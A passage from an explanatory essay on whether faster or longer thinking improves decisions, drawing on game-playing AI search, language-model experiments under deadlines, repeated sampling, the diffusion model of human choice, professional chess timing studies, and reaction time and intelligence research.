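Extra computation can also stop helping a program that does not search a tree. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so an early mistake can make a level unsolvable. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, mainly on harder levels, but the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The network had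 also learned to walk in circles before pushing a box, which gave it more time to improve its plan. Circling works because the boxes stay where they are, but in some games the clock keeps running while a program plans.

### What games leave out

Most of these programs are given the exact rules. When a chess program simulates moving a bishop, the simulated board is identical to the one the real move would produce, and simulating 20 moves ahead is just as accurate. Someone who imagines asking for a pay rise has a rough idea of how her manager will react, and an even rougher idea of how she would reply.

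DeepMind's MuZero searches without being given a game's exact rules, using a model learned from experience to predict the consequences of its actions. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave the trained program different amounts of search. In Go, it matched a program that had the exact rules, even with 10 seconds of search per move, about 100 times as much as in training. In Atari video games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for these games.

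In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) turned MuZero's predictions back into pictures. For Go, the predicted boards stayed fairly accurate over many moves. For the video games, the predictions got much worse after about five steps, which was as far ahead as the program had been trained to predict, and small moving objects such as the ball in Pong became blurred or misplaced. Planning could compensate for some of these errors, but very large searches could still make the program play worse.

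Real problems are often closer to the video games than to Go. Thompson and colleagues also found that ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. That improvement is useful, but forecasters have to simulate the atmosphere with approximate equations and incomplete measurements.

A program that searches using a game's exact rules can still evaluate positions wrongly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against the superhuman Go program KataGo by exploiting a flaw in KataGo's play. The flaw is an example of an error that many simulations can share.

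Games also have a clear goal. Every chess program can recognise checkmate, so its designers never have to decide what counts as winning. A couple considering a move to the countryside may predict the longer commute, the bigger garden and the cheaper mortgage quite accurately, but they still have to decide how much each matters to them. If they give too little weight to seeing their friends, simulating life in a thousand houses will help them find the house that best fits those mistaken priorities.

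## Experiments on language models that think under deadlines

Language models increasingly work on things that change while they think, such as a running experiment or a moving screen, unlike a chess board, which stays fixed while a program searches. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so thinking more takes more tokens and delays the answer. Researchers can vary how much a model thinks, how long it has, or how fast its environment changes, and count the errors.

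### Valuable answers that arrive too late

In *Late but Valuable* (2026), Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez tested models on simulated laboratory decisions. The model receives a few noisy measurements of a sample, such as a length of optical fibre, and must accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing and carries a tiny penalty for removing the sample. The simulated process has only 42 possible hidden states, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability *p* that a sample was good. Accepting is worth 2*p* − 1 points on average, and the best decision is to accept whenever that is above zero. A model's regret is how many expected points it loses compared with the best decision on the same measurements.

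The first experiment ignored time and compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Fast mode answers directly, while thinking mode can reason first. Over 1,200 decisions, thinking cut the average regret from 0.268 to 0.057. The model could also ask to keep measuring or adjusting the sample, although the timetable left no time for either. Most of fast mode's regret came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. The error resembles that of the father who forgot the school run, because the prompt gave the duration of every step and the cutoff, and the model only had to put them together.

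The researchers detected no further gain from telling Haiku to think harder. They also detected no gain from thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, whose regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking. Sonnet's fast-mode answers were already about as good as Haiku's answers with thinking, so it may have had less room to improve.

The researchers then added deadlines, and the system rejected the sample, which is the safe choice, if an answer came late. At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of Haiku's thinking answers arrived in time. On average, these were worth about 0.05 points more than rejecting, while the late ones would have been worth 0.25 points more. Thinking mode lets the model choose how much to reason, and 96% of the answers that arrived in time involved no reasoning. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53 points more than rejecting, but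 none met the deadline. The reasoning may not explain all of that difference, since Haiku may have reasoned longest about the samples where a good answer mattered most.

Because the researchers had recorded when each answer arrived, they could apply other deadlines to the same answers:

| Deadline | Points delivered by fast mode | Points delivered by thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 seconds | 0.0485 | 0.0230 |
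| 4 seconds | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| 6 seconds | 0.0501 | 0.1234 |
| 10 seconds | 0.0501 | 0.1597 |
| 60 seconds | 0.0501 | 0.1605 |

For a fixed set of answers, shortening the delays has the same effect as extending the deadline, so the table also shows what faster hardware could do. If every delay were about five times shorter, the answers that now meet the 10-second deadline would meet the 2.1-second one, and thinking would deliver seven times as much value. A further sixfold speed-up would add less than 0.001 points, because nearly all the answers would already be on time.

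Fast mode's lead at 2.1 seconds is less certain than the other results. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 new decisions, thinking came out slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance. Late answers were again worth more than on-time ones, but about three times as much instead of five.

Measuring quality and punctuality separately hides the problem. Haiku's thinking answers were worth 0.16 points on average and 45% were on time, which suggests a delivered value of 0.45 × 0.16, or about 0.07. The true figure was 0.023, because the deadline removed the best answers. For valid answers, the size of the mistake is:

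overestimate = share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual ones)

Here that gives 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.20, or about 0.05. Even when the researchers calculated it within groups of similar decisions, the predicted value of thinking was twice the actual value.

A smaller comparison of four models, with more of the hard decisions, shows where the benefit of speed ends. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, delivered 0.047 points by 2.1 seconds because most of its answers were late. With unlimited time it delivered 0.454, while the exact calculation delivered 0.476. Greater speed could therefore increase Opus's value almost tenfold, but more thought could then add at most 0.022 points without another measurement. Haiku still had a regret of 0.057 when extra effort stopped helping, so its remaining errors came from the model rather than the evidence.

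The decisions are simple and invented, and all four models come from one company. A program that applies the exact formula would beat all four. But because the best answer is known, researchers can tell errors caused by lateness from errors caused by bad judgement, which is rarely possible in a real laboratory.

### More output, slower answers

Like the launderette with extra machines, a computer can do more work per second while each customer waits longer. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics chip with a 45-second deadline and increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56:

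| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (tokens per second) | 140 | 438 |
| Speed of each thinking answer (tokens per second) | 36 | 17 |
| Average wait before the first token | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

An answer arrives in time only if it is shorter than what the model can generate for that request between the first token and the deadline. That limit was roughly 1,500 tokens with 8 requests at once and about 600 with 56. The average answer with thinking was around 1,400 tokens long, so with 56 requests almost none of the thinking arrived in time to affect a decision, even though the chip generated three times as many thinking tokens per second as it did with 8.

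### Slowing down the world

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small computer games that models play from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the player types a code by clicking keys that drift around the screen. The researchers could slow a game's clock without changing the model, which is nearly the same as speeding up the model.

At its extra-high effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 9% of the games at normal speed. It won 17% when the games ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. The model won 75% when the game paused until it took each action.

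This is the most direct evidence from language models that faster thinking prevents errors, since only the relative speed changes between conditions. Astra still lost 25% of games with the clock stopped, and those losses must have other causes. Such causes explain most of the failures of a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, whose success rate across all difficulty levels rose from 6% to only 30% with pausing.

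Extra effort helped Astra more when the game ran slower. At normal speed, Astra won 8% of games with low effort and 9% with extra-high effort, because the delay offset the benefit of thinking longer. When the game ran 64 times slower, it won 42% and 57%, respectively. *Gaia2* (2026), an earlier test of AI assistants, reported a similar pattern: OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks.

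One of the researchers played 20 of the games without having seen them before and won 9, five times Astra's win rate. The researcher took about two minutes per game, compared with Astra's seven. With one player and 20 games, the comparison is rough, but it illustrates that a human brain can react faster than a model running on transistors, even though its neurons are slower.

Astra did better when it could write programs to handle the steps that had to be fast while it handled those that needed thought. For the drifting keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. With such scripts it won 31% of games at normal speed.

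### Learning how long to think

An agent with limited speed can still use its time well. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Finding the Time to Think*, using AlphaZero-style game programs rather than language models. The researchers could set the length of each search precisely.

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game moves on whether or not the program has chosen a move. The program can use its neural network to suggest a move in about two milliseconds, or it can search for one to four frames, running 32 simulations per frame. While it searches, it plays the network's quick suggestions. The search takes these moves into account, so it plans for the position the game will be in when its own move is played.

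Muppidi and colleagues added a small network, the gate, that takes the state of the game as input and sets how many frames to spend thinking. Running the gate once takes far less time than a search, so deciding how long to think adds little delay. They trained the gate by trial and error on the game's score and left the planner unchanged. The gate did not have to calculate the value of computation explicitly, because thinking too long lowered the score.

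The experiments also included two board games, Hex and Go, in which the board does not change while a player thinks, but each player's total time is limited. When a player's time runs out, its moves come from the network's quick suggestions.

| Game | Best fixed search length | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.9 | 16.5 |
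| Speed Hex (expected score) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every policy ran the same average number of simulations per frame, so the 65% gain in Tetris came entirely from choosing when to think. On a nearly empty Tetris board, where almost any placement will do, the gate reacted at once, and on a crowded one it often searched for the full four frames. In Pac-Man it reacted quickly when a ghost was close and planned further ahead when the ghosts were far away. Choosing the thinking time at random did worse than any fixed time in the games where the researchers report this comparison.

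In Snake, the best fixed policy was the shortest search, so always searching longer would have led to worse play. The gate improved on that policy by searching longer when the snake had few safe moves.

The researchers also ran the experiment outside the simulation, with the game on one graphics chip and the planner on another, at 8 to 12 frames a second. At 9 frames a second, the scores were close to the simulated ones. But the planner had a perfect simulator of each game, which few real tasks provide.

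Language models can learn the same kind of restraint. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of Frogger and Snake that advance after a fixed number of tokens. They started with slow games, gradually sped them up, and showed the model each change in the game while it was still reasoning. With a move every 50 tokens, this model scored 0.85 on the kinds of Snake task it had trained on, while an otherwise similar model trained on games that waited for it scored 0.02. Giving the second model 200 tokens per move, equivalent to a fourfold speed-up, raised its score only to 0.16, so in this experiment learning to work within the available time helped far more than the extra time did.

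### Hundreds of attempts at one question

Repeated sampling is the closest language models come to simulating hundreds of options. The same model answers a question many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and the system returns one of the answers. The attempts can run in parallel, so this method needs throughput more than serial speed.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, then:

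chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* at 5%, a hundred attempts include a right answer 99.4% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that models do worse on real sets of questions than the formula suggests, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but even a million attempts will produce right answers to only half the questions.

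The system must also identify the right answer among its attempts. If it can't check them, it can return the most common answer, which works when wrong answers are scattered. But when one mistake is more common than the right answer, adding attempts eventually makes the vote less accurate. For example, if 30% of attempts are right, 40% make the same mistake and the remaining 30% all differ, ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time. Yet a single attempt is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right.

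Bay and Yearick measured this gap in published records of repeated attempts by two older Llama models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a similar comparison for a newer model, Qwen3-30B, but selects the answer that the model itself gave the highest average probability per token.

| Model and task | Attempts | One attempt right | Some attempt right | Selected answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
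| Llama 3 8B, school maths | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% (vote) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, competition maths | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% (vote) |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning questions | 80 | 76% | 92% | 66% (model's confidence) |

Voting helped both Llama models, but the smaller one gained little after the first 64 attempts. Selecting answers by confidence made Qwen3-30B less accurate than answering once. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used a separately trained checker to select answers, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On a set of hard problems, going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 60% to 69%, but the share the system got right stayed at 38%.

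Most of these models are small or old, but newer ones have the same problem. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that even for leading models, the best of many attempts at an agentic task is still considerably better than a single attempt. With a recent method in which the model checks its own answers, selection fell further short of perfect as the number of candidates rose.

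A reliable outside check can identify the good candidate, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests running the code, testing it or checking a proof. But such a check doesn't improve the attempts themselves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and software for graphics chips, where a checker could score every attempt. Making more independent attempts and keeping the best soon brought little further improvement. With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Working in teams raised the average quality of a result, and having several teams still let the system pick a result that happened to turn out well. A single team of 100 did worse than the small teams on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

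### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A fast model could also use its speed to reason for longer about one answer. This usually helps on hard problems, but several experiments have found exceptions.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial questions with irrelevant details added. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the researchers had it reason longer. It tended to identify the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

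DeepSeek R1 seemed to have the largest drop in accuracy with five distractions, from 70% on its shorter answers to 30% on its longer ones, when it chose the length itself. When the researchers asked it for more reasoning, accuracy did not fall in the same way. The longer answers may have been a result of confusion rather than the cause of the errors.

Other researchers have interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this mainly with small models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of maths problems with diagrams, one of these models, R1-VL, scored 26% without reasoning and 53% with its usual amount. It would have scored 69% if it had stopped when it first had the right answer, so further reasoning also changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

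Stopping a model at exactly those points would require already knowing the answers. The method also counts lucky guesses along the way as correct answers. But guessing is unlikely to explain everything, because models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a guess is more likely to be right.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 16 answers at each stopping point to reduce the role of luck. Across six open models, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 9 percentage points below its peak, and 64% of the reasoning came after the peak. The loss was 17 points on difficult science questions and under 2 on a standard maths test. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because 16 answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and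 picking the highest of several rough estimates tends to overstate the peak (the optimizer's curse). Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged.

A model that ran a thousand times faster could write the same reasoning in a thousandth of the time, with no loss of accuracy. It risks more errors if it spends the saved time on further reasoning and cannot tell that it should stop.

That risk seems to be greatest when the evidence is missing. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) compares answerable questions with questions that the available information cannot settle, where the correct response is to recognise this. Models that answered directly recognised it 77% of the time. The figure fell with each instruction to reason at greater length, to 62% at the longest setting. On the answerable questions, accuracy started at 84% and changed by less than two points on average.

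## Studies of people who decide quickly or slowly

People, like reasoning models, can answer at once or take longer, and their quick answers tend to contain more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, it occurs in humans, monkeys, rodents and insects. The best-known explanation is the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. Researchers can use the model to work out when a faster mind would make fewer errors and when it would only make them sooner.

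### Evidence, noise and boundaries

Suppose a woman on a train is trying to remember whether she locked her front door. In the diffusion model, she decides as follows:

1. Her running total of evidence starts halfway between two boundaries, one for "locked" and one for "not locked".
2. Her memory keeps adding evidence, which on average moves the total towards the correct answer. The speed of this movement is the drift rate, *v*.
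3. Random noise, of size *s*, also pushes the total back and forth.
4. When the total reaches a boundary, she settles on that answer.

She makes an error when noise carries the total to the wrong boundary first. If *a* is the distance between the boundaries, then:

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*va*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²)

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that the model also adds a fixed non-decision time for steps such as preparing and making the response.

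With *v* and *s* both set to 1 and time in seconds, the formulas give:

| Boundary separation | Error rate | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.23 seconds |
| 2 | 12% | 0.76 seconds |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.93 seconds |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2.99 seconds |

Doubling the separation from 2 to 4 cuts errors from 12% to 1.8% and takes about 2.5 times as long. After that, each extra second cuts errors by a factor of about seven. Extra time helps far more here than in the few-samples model, where a quarter of choices stayed wrong however long the driver thought. This is because the diffusion model assumes the evidence never runs out, whereas a real memory of locking a door contains a limited amount.

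According to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, experimenters can lower the model's drift rate by making the task harder, and move its boundaries by telling people to hurry or to be careful. This division is only approximate, since the paper on qualitative trade-off effects reports some effects that the model can't explain if hurrying changes only the boundaries.

### Speeding up the whole process

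If the woman's whole decision process ran *k* times faster, her memory would deliver *k* times as much evidence per second. The drift rate would become *kv*. But the noise would also arrive *k* times faster, so *s*² would become *ks*². In the error formula, the two *k*s cancel:

(*kv*)*a* ÷ (*ks*²) = *va* ÷ *s*²

Her error rate would therefore stay the same. If she ran a thousand times faster with a boundary separation of 2, she would still be wrong 12% of the time, but would answer in less than a millisecond.

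To make fewer errors, she has to use the time she saves to gather more evidence before deciding, which means moving the boundaries further apart. If she ran 2.5 times faster, she could double the separation, answer in the same 0.76 seconds as before and be wrong only 1.8% of the time.

Better evidence, such as a clearer memory, makes decisions both faster and more accurate. If the drift rate doubled while the noise and boundaries stayed the same, her errors would fall to 1.8% and she would answer in 0.48 seconds instead of 0.76.

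Misleading evidence can make caution harmful. Suppose she vividly remembers locking the door, but the memory is from yesterday. The drift now runs towards the wrong answer, so increasing the separation from 2 to 4 raises her error rate from 88% to 98%. The driver's false belief about the tunnel creates the same problem.

All of this assumes that the evidence comes from inside the mind. In a common laboratory task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are drifting left or right. The screen sets the pace of the dots, so a faster brain would not get the evidence any sooner. Suppose a volunteer watches for 0.76 seconds on average and needs another 0.3 seconds to process the picture and respond. Even unlimited mental speed could save her at most 0.3 seconds. Using all of that time to watch the dots for longer would reduce her error rate from 12% to 7.6% at best.

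### Professional chess players

The model's predictions are harder to test outside the laboratory, because researchers have to know which decision was right. Chess programs now play so much better than people that researchers can use them to judge moves. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*. The players were professionals with Elo ratings of at least 2,500, and each had at least two hours for a game. The economists left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory.

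A move counted as good if Stockfish 14 chose it after searching to a depth of 24 moves. By this standard, the professionals found the best move 56.5% of the time. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes per move, though the times varied widely.

When the economists compared moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the best move. On average, a move that took ten minutes was about 20 points less likely to be the best one than a move that took one minute.

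*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) is a larger analysis that covers more than 215,000 moves and adds two faster kinds of chess. The association appeared in all three kinds. In blitz, where players typically have 3 to 10 minutes for the whole game, each extra second went with a drop of about one point. The economists also sorted the moves in each kind of chess into ten equal groups by thinking time. The chance of playing the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, so a few instant, obvious moves can't explain the result.

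### Do hard positions explain it?

The obvious objection is that players think longest about the hardest positions, where they are also most likely to go wrong. The diffusion model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a player faces an easy decision with a drift rate of 2 and a hard one with a drift rate of 0.5, and keeps the boundary separation at 2 for both:

| | Error rate | Average decision time |
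|---|---|---|
| Easy decision | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| Hard decision | 27% | 0.92 |
| Hard decision, separation doubled | 12% | 3.05 |

In the first two rows, the slower decision is much worse, but the extra time did not cause the errors. Spending even more time on the hard decision would have more than halved them.

Sunde and colleagues anticipated the objection and controlled in the 2022 study for the time left on the player's clock, the number of positions Stockfish had to examine, and the gap in value between the best move and the second best. With these controls, the drop per minute shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6. In the larger study, similar controls removed only about a fifth of the association.

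The economists tried other measures of difficulty, including the number of legal moves and the depth at which Stockfish first found the best move. They also used Maia, a program that predicts human moves without searching ahead. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, reports that the basic relationship held in these checks.

The controls therefore rule out the possibility that the pattern comes entirely from positions that are hard for a computer. It could still come from positions that are hard for the particular player, which is the most important version of the objection. One grandmaster may see the right move immediately because they studied a similar position the week before, while another who has never seen anything like it may think for twenty minutes, even though Stockfish would give the same difficulty score in both cases.

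Players also decide when to stop thinking. They play a clearly winning move when they see one, but keep looking if they find a problem with every candidate. Sunde and colleagues explain their results this way, using a version of the diffusion model in which players start out unsure how much better one move is than another. Further thought still gives a player more information, but players make the clearest decisions early, so the slow decisions tend to be the less clear ones. In this account, that sorting outweighs the benefit of further thought.

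An earlier paper by the same economists, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), compares professional chess players with a chess program limited to roughly human strength. When the professionals moved quickly, they departed from the program's choices more often, but they also played better. The economists suggest that experience lets players quickly recognise good moves that a calculation of similar strength would miss.

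### Giving players more time in the same position

A better test holds the position fixed and varies the time players have. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, collected more than 12,000 moves from each of two middlegame positions in games on the website Lichess. Players started these games with between 1 and 15 minutes each.

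In one position, the move that Stockfish rated best after a shallow search was also the best after a deep search. Players in slower games chose no better there than players in faster ones. In the other position, a deep search found a different move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time made better moves here, although the improvement soon levelled off. Weaker players improved the most, while stronger players already played well in the fastest games.

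This is good evidence that the chess professionals' long thoughts did not cause their bad moves. It is not conclusive, because it covers only two positions and people chose which kind of game to play. But *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites five earlier studies in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves when they had more time.

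Russek and colleagues' own analysis of more than 12 million games helps explain the paradox. They measured the benefit of computation in each position by comparing the moves Stockfish ranked best after a shallow search and after a deep one. Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, and stronger players matched their time more closely to it. If people think longer in positions where their first idea is likely to be wrong, their slow moves will include many errors even though the thinking helps.

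The two Lichess positions are better evidence about a faster mind than the average over all moves. Extra speed would not help in the first position, and in the second it would help only until the player found the better move.

### The order in which options come to mind

Studies suggest that experts usually consider only a few options when making good decisions, so it isn't obvious that a mind able to compare more would have an advantage.

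In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked medium-strength and strong players to think aloud about four difficult positions. The first moves they mentioned were much better than random legal moves, so the players had filtered out most of the bad options before comparing any.

In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed 85 handball players video scenes of attacks, froze the picture and asked what the person with the ball should do. Each player answered immediately, then named other options and finally chose the one they thought best. Options that came to mind early tended to be better than later ones. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced players do well by thinking of a few options and taking the first.

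*When to blink and when to think*, a later experiment with 54 handball players, reports that those who preferred to decide by intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the most intuitive, so their skill may explain both the preference and the results.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 chess players, including grandmasters. The players named about three moves per position on average, and move quality fell from the first to the second and again from the second to the third.

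Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with weaker players in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. They gave 92 players the same four positions, with 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and another four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. The players came up with 2.2 options on average and returned to their first idea 37% of the time. Unlike in the original study, the first options were not significantly better than the later ones. Higher-rated players also tended to name more options, although the researchers had predicted fewer.

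The benefit of thinking faster depends heavily on the order in which options come to mind. Suppose an expert's first idea is the best available option half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. The first two ideas then include the best option 75% of the time, the first five 97% and the first ten 99.9%. Considering several hundred options instead of ten would bring almost no benefit. Someone whose ideas come in random order would gain more, because the hundredth option would be as likely to be the best as the first. Having time to consider more options may therefore help novices more than experts.

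### Planning further ahead

Experts may consider only a few moves, but they seem to look further ahead than novices. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions.

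Nobody can observe a plan directly, so the researchers inferred it from people's moves. They built a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising lines of play. It also leaves out some features at random, which produces human-like mistakes. They adjusted the program to match each person's choices as closely as possible, then measured how many moves ahead it searched. The program correctly predicted 41% of the moves they had not used to adjust it, and the squares it searched resembled the ones people looked at.

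Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their Elo ratings rose by about 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed a similar increase over their first 100 games.

The players also moved faster in later sessions, so extra time does not explain why they planned further ahead. In a separate memory test, stronger players more accurately reconstructed the features that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper perception of these features lets experts evaluate more positions per second and so plan further ahead. If so, part of human expertise is faster thinking, though practice produces it without making neurons fire faster.

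These findings fit the studies of option generation better than they first seem to. An expert can consider two or three moves and follow each a long way, which is close to the best strategy under the theory of planning with limited capacity. The exact depth is uncertain. The program's estimates of four to six moves are higher than players report, and they fall when the program is set to stop searching once its choice is unlikely to change. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* calculates that the program expands its search an average of 636 times per move when its settings match human players. If people search the same way, they already run hundreds of small simulations for each decision, but the figure describes the best-fitting program, and the brain may reach the same moves in another way.

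The researchers also tested directly whether more time leads to better play. They had another 30 people play with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, assigned at random for each game. People planned about 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but they did not play any better. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow a small improvement, though not a large one.

The program's settings suggest that people overlooked features more often at the longest time limit, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. If their attention lapsed because more time had passed, a faster mind could finish the same planning before its attention lapsed. If the lapses came from keeping track of a longer plan, a faster mind would have just as many. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because people who had more time also planned more.

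## Whether thinking speed measures intelligence

Some people think faster than others, so psychologists can check whether quick thinkers also reason better. They usually study general intelligence, or *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If people were intelligent because they thought quickly, a mind with faster neurons might reach better answers as well as quicker ones.

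### Reaction times and test scores

On average, people with higher intelligence scores react faster. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found this link in many measures of speed. For some measures, it was stronger when the task was more complex. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, report that the correlations in that review range from −0.22, when people press a single button as soon as a signal appears, to −0.4, when they choose among eight. A correlation of −1 would mean that reaction times fall in a perfectly straight line as scores rise, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

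Der and Deary's study is more representative than most, because its 2,196 participants came from the general population around Glasgow. Each person pressed a button when a zero appeared, then did a harder version with four digits and four buttons, and took a test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

| Age | Average time, one button | Correlation with test score | Average time, four buttons | Correlation with test score |
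|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 ms | −0.27 | 539 ms | −0.44 |
| 50 | 318 ms | −0.30 | 623 ms | −0.47 |
| 69 | 354 ms | −0.32 | 729 ms | −0.53 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For the 50-year-olds, that share is 9% with one button and 22% with four. The link is strong by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation in test scores unexplained. Mixing the age groups would have strengthened the four-button correlation to −0.58, because older people are slower and also score lower. Studies that mix ages may therefore overstate the link.

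The reasoning test has 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, so a quick person can score higher just by reaching more questions. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed Tasks...*, tried to remove this effect. They gave 200 people four sets of visual puzzles with limits of three or four minutes, and used a statistical model to separate reasoning ability from the effect of running out of time. The correlation between reasoning and reaction time was −0.42 before the correction and slightly weaker after it, so the time limit explains only a little of the link.

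The researchers also split reaction time into a basic part, which was the same however many buttons there were, and the extra time people needed as the number of choices grew. After the correction, only the extra time was related to reasoning. The basic part, which presumably includes noticing the signal and moving a finger, predicted only who ran out of time. This suggests that raw quickness matters less than how well a person copes with added complexity, though the result may not hold for everyone because three quarters of the participants were university students.

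### What the drift rate measures

The drift rate in the diffusion model should measure thinking speed better than reaction time does, because the model separates the time spent deciding from the time spent seeing the signal and pressing the button. The model also takes errors into account.

Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, used it to study executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention. In one of the nine tasks, people reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring arrows on either side that pointed the other way. Other tasks required them to keep updating what they remembered or to switch between two rules. The 148 participants also did three simple tasks that made few such demands.

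People with high drift rates on one executive task tended to have them on the others, so the nine tasks shared a common factor. Drift rates on the three simple tasks explained that factor completely, and the researchers found nothing left over that was specific to controlling attention. The speed factor, which they call speed of information uptake, had a correlation of 0.46 with intelligence.

The result supports the idea that intelligence depends on speed less strongly than the name "speed of information uptake" suggests. Researchers usually set the noise in the diffusion model to a fixed value and measure everything else against it, so a person's drift rate is the strength of her evidence relative to the noise. It doubles if her evidence becomes twice as strong or if the noise halves, and neither change requires her neurons to work faster.

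Her estimated drift rate would also double if everything in her brain ran four times faster, because evidence would build up four times as fast while the size of the noise only doubled. A high drift rate alone can't show whether a person has fast neurons or clear evidence.

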